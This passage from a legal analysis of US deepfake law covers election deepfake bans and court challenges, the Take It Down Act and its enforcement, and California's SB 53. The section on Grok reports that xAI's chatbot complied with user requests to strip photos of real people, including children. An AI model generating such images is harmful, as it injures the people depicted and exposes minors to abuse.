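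Hawaii's legislators could replace "risk" with "harm", but then the law might apply too late to help. Nobody can show that a fake damaged a candidate's electoral prospects until people have voted, and even then it is hard to separate the effect of one video from the effects of everything else in a campaign. Harm to reputation is easier to establish, which is one reason defamation law concentrates on it.

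The law also failed the tailoring requirement. Park thought targeted replies to deceptive media and a public campaign on digital literacy were workable alternatives that would restrict less speech. Her reasoning closely follows Mendez's and has the same weakness when a fake appears just before an election.

AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, criticized Act 191 for giving satirists too little protection. Montana's experience suggests that exempting satire only partly solves this problem. SB 25 exempted satire but did not define it. The state's lawyers and election regulator both eventually agreed that the exemption covered Bartel's mailers, but Bartel still spent four months under investigation during an election year.

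### Minnesota's ban survives on timing

Minnesota's ban has no express exemption for satire or labelled deepfakes, so it looks more vulnerable than the laws in Montana and Hawaii. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody of Kamala Harris, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his work, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to block it.

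Kohls lost because he labels his videos as parody, and the judges concluded that the law doesn't cover labelled parody, so he had no standing to sue. Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that Franson, who had reposted without such a label, did have standing. The court noted that a sitting governor and a U.S. senator had thought one of Kohls's videos realistic. A label can matter even under a ban that doesn't mention labels, because it affects whether a reasonable person would believe the fake.

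Franson lost for a different reason. She had waited 16 months after the law passed to request a preliminary injunction. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request normally involves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court left Minnesota free to enforce the ban during the litigation but did not uphold it.

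X Corp. brought a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, is too vague, and can't be applied to platforms because Section 230 protects them. Bartel's lawyers wrote in mid-August 2026 that only courts in California and Hawaii had ruled on whether such laws are constitutional, so the X case had apparently not yet produced a decision on that question.

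If a Minnesota court rules on the free speech question, it will have to follow *281 Care Committee*, the Eighth Circuit decision that struck down the state's earlier ban on false statements about ballot measures. Minnesota could argue, as California did, that a fabricated recording is different from a false argument. But the Eighth Circuit also faulted the state for relying on common sense instead of evidence that lies had changed elections, so Minnesota would need stronger evidence this time.

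### How much the rulings prove

Challengers have won in California, Hawaii and Montana, but all three victories came from trial judges in the Ninth Circuit, whose binding precedents are unusually helpful to challengers. In *Imperial Sovereign Court v. Knudsen* (2026), another case against Montana, the Ninth Circuit held that a content-based restriction that fails strict scrutiny is invalid in all its applications, so a state there cannot save such a law by pointing to the worst deepfakes it would stop. The Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled on deepfakes, but may do so in the pending appeal over AB 2655.

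Bartel's lawyers also made an argument that would defeat almost any deepfake law. They quoted *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), in which the Supreme Court said it had recognized only one permissible ground for restricting political speech, preventing corruption or its appearance. But that case concerned a limit on repaying candidates' loans to their own campaigns, not forged recordings. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court had written that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

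That still allows some laws. The table shows how four designs for such laws would apply to Kramer's call and to two ads from Jones's campaign. One ad uses a fake confession by Smith with an accurate disclaimer. The other uses a realistic fake of Jones rescuing a child.

| Design | Kramer's call | Fake confession by Smith | Fake rescue by Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on lies about when and how to vote | Possibly illegal | Legal | Legal |
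| Ban on false claims of source | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Ban on defamatory deepfakes | Probably legal | Illegal if Smith can prove defamation | Legal |
| AI label on all political messages made with AI | Needs a label | Needs a label | Needs a label |

### Lies about when and how to vote

This design has the strongest support. Besides the statement in *Mansky*, it has some support from the law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Bartel's lawyers cite. He thinks narrow restrictions on lies about election procedures may pose fewer problems than restrictions on lies about candidates. An official can check a polling date without taking sides in the campaign. But the statement in *Mansky* is only a footnote in a case about political clothing at polling places, so it does not settle how such a law should be written.

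In *United States v. Mackey*, prosecutors relied on an old law instead. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images on Twitter that looked like Hillary Clinton ads, telling her supporters they could vote by text message. The number shown received texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers. The images did not require AI, though software can now produce similar ones in any language within seconds.

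Prosecutors charged Mackey under a law Congress passed in 1870 to protect Black voters from the Ku Klux Klan. The law makes it a crime to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone exercising a constitutional right. A jury convicted him in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

In July 2025 the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal. The 1870 law punishes an agreement, so posting the images was not enough, even if he meant to stop people from voting. The government relied on private message groups in which other users had discussed and shared similar images, but it could not prove that he had seen those discussions, much less joined a plan. The judges therefore did not decide whether the law covers deception or whether the First Amendment protects it.

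A statute written for the purpose could drop the requirement of a conspiracy, which makes little sense when one person can run the whole scheme from a laptop. Defendants could still dispute what a message meant. "Vote by text" is plainly false, but Kramer's "save your vote" was ambiguous enough for him to contest at trial. More importantly, the statute would not cover most of the deepfakes in the 2026 campaign, which ridiculed or misquoted candidates and gave no voting instructions.

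### False claims of source

A law could instead ban posing as a candidate, party or election office. It would resemble the narrow reading of Section 30124(a) but apply to everyone. Courts have long accepted bans on impersonating officials. A judge would only have to decide who sent the message, not whether its criticism was fair. Mackey's images would probably have violated such a law, because they carried a false notice that Clinton's campaign had paid for them.

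A law against misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication would still need careful wording. The Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), so the law would have to target people who give a false name and not those who give none. A Texas court has already struck down that state's clause on such misrepresentation. An attack ad with an accurate disclaimer would also remain legal, even if it convincingly fabricated an opponent's words.

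### Deepfakes that are already defamatory

A legislature could limit its law to deepfakes that meet the existing test for defamation, including actual malice. This would fix the flaw that Park found in Hawaii's "risk" standard, and it would allow only the person depicted to sue.

Such a law might add very little, since Smith can already sue for defamation. Its main benefit would be speed, perhaps through a guaranteed hearing within days. But a judge who rushes may suppress a real recording that a candidate falsely calls a deepfake, and courts are especially reluctant to ban speech before a full trial. The Fourth Circuit's ruling against North Carolina in *Grimmett* also suggests that a state cannot single out defamation of political candidates. A law that gave quick hearings to anyone defamed by a deepfake, not just candidates, would be legally safer.

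### A neutral label

The fourth design requires a short label on every political ad that uses AI to create or substantially alter what people see or hear, whether the ad attacks an opponent or praises its sponsor. California's AB 2355 is a law of this kind for candidates and political committees. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) noted that AB 2355 remained law when Mendez blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. But he was not considering AB 2355, so its survival is little evidence that it is constitutional.

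A neutral label would avoid the viewpoint objection that hurt California and Montana. A state could also argue that a plain statement of how a campaign made an ad is closer to a disclaimer than Montana's warning that the ad only appears "authentic or truthful" is. A court might then apply the more lenient test for disclaimers.

A neutral labeling rule would also cover a great deal of harmless material. A candidate who used AI to replace a cloudy sky would need a label, and experiments suggest that the label would make viewers trust her less. A judge could reasonably ask how that protects voters from deception. If the legislature exempted harmless changes, officials would again have to decide which fakes mislead people. If it required labels only on attacks, the law would again discriminate by viewpoint.

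Courts may also apply strict scrutiny to any compelled statement in a political ad, as Mendez did. The question has already come up in New Mexico, which is outside the Ninth Circuit. In *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in August, the website The Babylon Bee asked a federal court to block a state law that requires a government-scripted label on ads containing "materially deceptive media". New Mexico's label applies only to deceptive content, so a ruling against it would not necessarily defeat a neutral label requirement.

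## When is a new federal statute needed?

Congress can close some of the gaps in older laws with a new statute, but a statute does little when an agency cannot act or the First Amendment protects what people want to stop. The table sorts the gaps by what could close them.

| Gap | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves out the person responsible | Section 30124(a) does not cover super PACs | A statute that applies to everyone |
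| The law does not forbid the act | On the narrow reading, an honestly attributed ad can contain a fabricated confession | A statute that forbids the act, if the First Amendment allows it |
| Nobody has the duty | No federal law requires AI labels on campaign ads | A statute that creates the duty, within the same limit |
| The agency cannot act | The FEC has no quorum | New commissioners, or a statute that lets someone else enforce the law |
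| The Constitution protects the conduct | A labelled parody of a candidate | A change in the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, or a constitutional amendment |

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the clearest example of Congress closing legal gaps that AI had exposed. It covers sexual deepfakes and real intimate images published without the consent of the person shown.

### What older laws offered victims

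The National Association of Counties' *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law* reports that nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images without consent. But legislators had written many of these laws with real photographs in mind. New York's law expressly covers altered images, while Ohio still had no law specifically on deepfakes in September 2026.

Federal prosecutors could charge someone who used such images to threaten, extort or harass a victim. They could also charge people with distributing obscene material across state lines, but the Congressional Research Service (2022) pointed out that not all nonconsensual pornography is legally obscene. A man who posted a fake nude of a colleague and never contacted her might not have broken any federal criminal law.

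In 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue the person who disclosed an intimate image. The statute does not mention digitally made or altered images, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) says it is unsettled whether the statute covers deepfakes. Even if it does, the victim has to identify the poster and pay for a lawsuit while the image keeps spreading.

Many victims mainly want the image taken down, and the older laws helped least with removal because Section 230 shielded the website. A state law ordering removal would have faced the same Section 230 objection that defeated California's AB 2655, so only Congress could reliably close this gap.

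### What the Act makes a crime

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect at once. Under Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it is a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person. If that person is an adult, prosecutors must prove four further things:

- The person did not consent to publication.
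- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

If the person depicted is a minor, prosecutors need only prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence for publishing a fake is two years in prison if it depicts an adult and three if it depicts a minor. Threatening to publish one is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months for a fake of an adult and 30 months for a fake of a minor.

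These provisions apply to anyone, so a super PAC that posted a realistic sexual deepfake of Smith could face prosecution whether or not it worked with Jones. They would not cover the deepfake of Smith admitting to a bribe.

The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. It also does not define "publish," and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court might decide that sending an image to one other person is not publishing. However, one federal court, interpreting a different section of the same communications law, treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing. This matters because a harasser can do great damage by sending a fake to one person, such as the victim's employer.

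A forgery must also be indistinguishable from a real image to a reasonable person. That test suits political deepfakes better than sexual ones. A fake confession does most of its harm by deceiving people, whereas a fake sex video can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. A defendant might argue that a video with a large AI label falls outside the definition. Prosecutors could answer that the depiction is just as realistic with the label, even if viewers know it is fake.

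### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to let people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. The same requirement applies to sites that regularly publish such images as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

The person shown in an image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. It does not have to look for new images that nobody has reported.

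The better reading of the Take It Down Act is that platforms must remove deepfakes, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took that position in letters to companies, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*. But a platform could point out that the criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions mention only the first. A court could infer that platforms need not remove deepfakes at all, and after *Loper Bright* it would decide the question for itself.

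A platform could also argue that its Section 230 immunity survives, because the Act's removal provisions do not mention that section. The FTC would reply that Congress must have meant to displace the immunity, since a removal duty that platforms could ignore would be pointless. Congress could have avoided this dispute by adding one sentence about Section 230 to the Act.

### Why the FTC enforces it

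Congress put the FTC in charge of enforcement by treating a platform's failure to comply as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency could then use its existing investigators and procedures, and Congress did not have to design a new system.

This choice also gave the FTC a stronger penalty than it has under Section 5. The agency can seek up to $53,088 per violation, even for a company's first violation. Congress also extended the FTC's authority to nonprofit platforms.

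Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubted that the FTC was suited to the job. "They are now in the business of regulating content moderation," she told CyberScoop, and she thought doing it properly would take resources comparable to those of the largest social media companies. The Act does not let a victim sue a platform that ignores her request. If the FTC lacks the staff or the will to pursue the platform, the victim, like a candidate who complains to the FEC, can do little to enforce her right.

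### The first months of enforcement

When the removal duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. Ferguson had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they appeared to be breaking the Act by giving victims no way to request removal of images on their sites, but it did not call the tools themselves illegal. The FTC also stated in its template letter that this was not a formal finding.

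On June 12, the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced that they had seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had carried thousands of fake nudes of famous women. Italian police had alerted them to the site, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ DHS* (2026). The seizure used the Act's criminal provisions. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names* reports that a federal judge issued the warrant after finding probable cause that the domains were being used to violate them.

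The FTC has been slower to go to court. It was still inviting complaints in late September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and no FTC lawsuit under the Act is publicly known.

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, and the material he made with AI included a pornographic video of a woman with her father, which he sent to her co-workers. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

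*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Strahler was sentenced to 15 years. Older offenses probably account for most of that sentence, because the Act's maximum terms for publishing forgeries are two and three years. The Act was also in force for only the last few weeks of his harassment campaign, which ran from December 2024 to June 2025. The case is therefore a weaker demonstration of the new law than it seems. Older laws could already punish a stalker who threatened his victims, so the Act matters more for someone who posts a fake without stalking or threatening anyone.

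### What each law could do about Grok

Around the end of 2025, people on X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. The technology blog Techdirt reports that Musk at first joined in, asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences".

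The episode happened after the Act's criminal provisions took effect but before its removal duty did. The table compares what the older laws and the new one could do.

| Conduct | Older laws | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a sexually explicit fake of a real child | A crime under laws on child sexual abuse material | Leaves such material to those laws |
| A user posts a realistic nude fake of an adult | Depends on the state | A federal crime if prosecutors can prove harm and the other elements |
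| A user posts a fake of an adult in a bikini | Usually no specific offense | Probably not covered |
| X refuses to remove a nude fake | Section 230 blocks most claims | Unlawful 48 hours after a valid request, but only since May 19, 2026 |
| xAI supplies the tool | Disputed in pending lawsuits | No ban on supplying it |

The older laws worked best in cases involving children. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X had reported them. Prosecutors did not need a new statute because the laws against such material apply no matter how someone made the image.

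Adults shown in fake bikini pictures had much weaker protection. The Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 statute, which covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably excluded much of what upset people about Grok. Congress could widen the definition, but a law against fake swimwear pictures would also cover many jokes and would be harder to defend in court.

xAI's own liability is the least settled question. Section 230 covers only content that someone else provided, and Grok produced these images itself, though at a user's request, so the people suing xAI have a better argument than they would against an ordinary website. A prosecutor using the Take It Down Act would still have to show that the company knowingly published a particular forgery, which is difficult when software answers thousands of requests without a person looking at them.

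Minnesota tried to close this gap with a 2026 ban on nudification technology. xAI sued to block the law three days before it was due to take effect on August 1. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, Techdirt reported. He did not rule that the law was constitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is unsympathetic to Musk but argues that the law is far too broad, partly because it isn't limited to images made without consent. The European Union's own ban on AI nudification apps began to apply in December 2026.

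### The free-speech objections

A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the Take It Down Act because it restricts images based on what they show, but its criminal provisions have a good chance of surviving. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, most of them under strict scrutiny. The Act's criminal provisions share the features that helped those laws survive, including a demanding mental-state requirement and an exception for matters of public concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, argued that the images it covers have little or no expressive value.

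However, the state cases concerned real images, and a deepfake does not reveal anything private. A court would have to accept that making someone appear naked in public is a comparable injury. It has good reason to, since answering bad speech with more speech, the usual First Amendment remedy, does very little here. Smith can tell voters that she never took a bribe, but telling them she never posed naked does not stop people from looking at the picture.

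The Take It Down Act's requirement of an identifiable person also helps it against First Amendment challenges. In August 2026, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated child sexual abuse material that depicts no real child. The case did not involve the Act, which applies only when there is a real victim.

The removal duty is more vulnerable. The criminal provision exempts matters of public concern and requires harm or an intent to harm, but the removal provisions contain neither limit. A platform might therefore have to take down a newsworthy picture that nobody could be prosecuted for posting. The Act gives the person who posted it no right to contest the removal and sets no penalty for a false request.

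The incentives also favor removal. A platform risks up to $53,088 if it wrongly keeps an image up, while the Act protects it from liability if it takes one down in good faith. Branum expected lawyers to always advise removal in doubtful cases. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that abusive requests could suppress lawful and consensual sexual expression. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on removal requests, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out.

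A quick remedy is worth some errors, because a wrongly removed picture can go back up, while people may copy an intimate image thousands of times before a court can act. But Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and still let posters appeal after a removal and penalized knowingly false requests.

### Three election bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law on election deepfakes. Three bills would close different gaps in Section 30124.

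The 2023 version of the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, as Cooksey describes it, would have banned anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media to influence an election or raise money. The Act would close the first two gaps in the table at the start of this section. A super PAC could no longer run the fake confession, even with an accurate disclaimer. The 2023 text also let the candidate depicted sue, so enforcement would not depend on an FEC that lacks a quorum.

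Of the three, this bill would face the strongest constitutional objection, because it most resembles California's AB 2839. The bill was narrower than the California law in some ways, such as exempting satire without requiring a label and giving the right to sue to the candidate rather than to every viewer. Those differences answer some of Judge Mendez's criticisms. His main criticism, that candidates can reply to a fake or sue for defamation, would still apply, because the First Amendment limits Congress as much as it limits California.

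The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require political ads to label AI-generated content. The 2023 version would have told the FEC to define that content, set criteria for identifying it in ads, and write the disclaimer rules. This express delegation would give the FEC discretion it lacks under Section 30124. But on a four-member commission, any one member could block the definitions and so keep the law from working as intended without openly opposing it.

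Representative Joseph Morelle of New York and four other Democrats introduced a newer labelling bill, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (H.R. 9922), in July 2026. It would amend FECA to require a statement in political ads that use generative AI for any image, audio or video footage. The House sent it to the Committee on House Administration, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

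The label would apply to every such ad, so it avoids the viewpoint objection. It would still face the other objections to neutral labels, that a court might apply strict scrutiny and that the duty could cover harmless uses of AI. The bill's stated purpose refers both to content "substantially generated" by AI and to "any image", so much would depend on the threshold in the final wording.

Under either labelling bill, Jones or a super PAC could still run the fake confession with a label. A labelling requirement may be the strictest rule that courts will accept for an ad that makes no false claim about who is speaking.

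A fourth option, which would be easier to defend, is for Congress to grant the FEC's 2022 request and apply the ban on posing as a candidate to everyone. Congress could do this by changing a few words in part (a), without mentioning AI. The amended ban would cover someone like Steve Kramer if he falsely claimed to speak for a candidate in a federal race, but it would not cover attack ads with honest disclaimers.

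### Should the law name the technology?

Powers Gardner and Cleland think legislators should regulate the deception, not the tool. They propose that conduct that is lawful without AI should generally not become unlawful because someone used AI, and that using a machine should not excuse otherwise unlawful conduct. A law against giving voters the wrong election date would then cover a robocall whether the caller cloned a voice or hired an actor.

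One proposal would limit election laws to concrete wrongs, such as lies about how to vote, impersonation, fabricated endorsements and hidden sponsors. The laws would apply only shortly before an election, and only to speakers who knew a claim was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting. They would concentrate on campaigns, committees and paid consultants. The proposal would cover a fake clip of Smith endorsing Jones. It does not clearly cover a fake clip of Smith confessing to a bribe, unless a court treats the clip as impersonation, which is the same dispute Public Citizen brought to the FEC.

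The restriction to campaign professionals protects ordinary people who share or remix a clip, but it might also exempt a private citizen who makes a convincing fake and posts it the night before an election. AI has made such people a greater concern, because a good fake no longer requires a studio or much money.

Supporters of AI-specific rules start from that change, arguing that a law designed for a few skilled forgers needs updating when anyone can produce forgeries in bulk. The voice clone of Joe Biden cost $150. Strahler made more than 700 images of real victims and animated figures with software on his phone. California and Public Citizen also stressed how fast fakes spread and how hard they are to disprove.

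These are good arguments for faster procedures, for duties on platforms and perhaps for heavier penalties, but weaker ones for defining the wrong by the use of AI. A victim suffers the same injury from a realistic fake nude whether the maker used Photoshop or a chatbot, and voters can believe a skilled mimic as easily as a cloned voice. A definition based on AI therefore draws an arbitrary line, as Minnesota's election law does by excluding fakes that depend on a mimic's skill.

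The Take It Down Act mostly avoids that problem. AI helped persuade Congress to act, but the Act's definition of a forgery covers "any other computer-generated or technological means", so a prosecutor does not have to prove which program the defendant used. Its criminal provisions also cover real photographs. Congress could draft an election law the same way, by requiring a notice on any realistic depiction of something that never happened. Powers Gardner and Cleland would probably prefer such a law to H.R. 9922, since they want disclosure rules to apply equally to ads made by people and by algorithms.

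### Duties that only an AI law can create

Writing laws that apply regardless of the tool used works for harms that people can cause in several ways, but less well when the danger comes from the technology itself. No older statute specified what a company had to do before releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. At most, the federal government could use the Defense Production Act to require reports.

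California created such duties in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

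SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. A technology-neutral version of these duties would make little sense, because legislators had to name the technology to say which companies must write a plan and what the plan must cover.

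A statute that names AI can also become outdated. A fixed computing threshold will cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own plan, but leaves the company to decide the level of risk at which it has to stop. Congress could set that level for the whole country. It could also displace the state duties without replacing them, as might happen under the preemption bill that Trump told White House advisers to draft in his December 2025 executive order.
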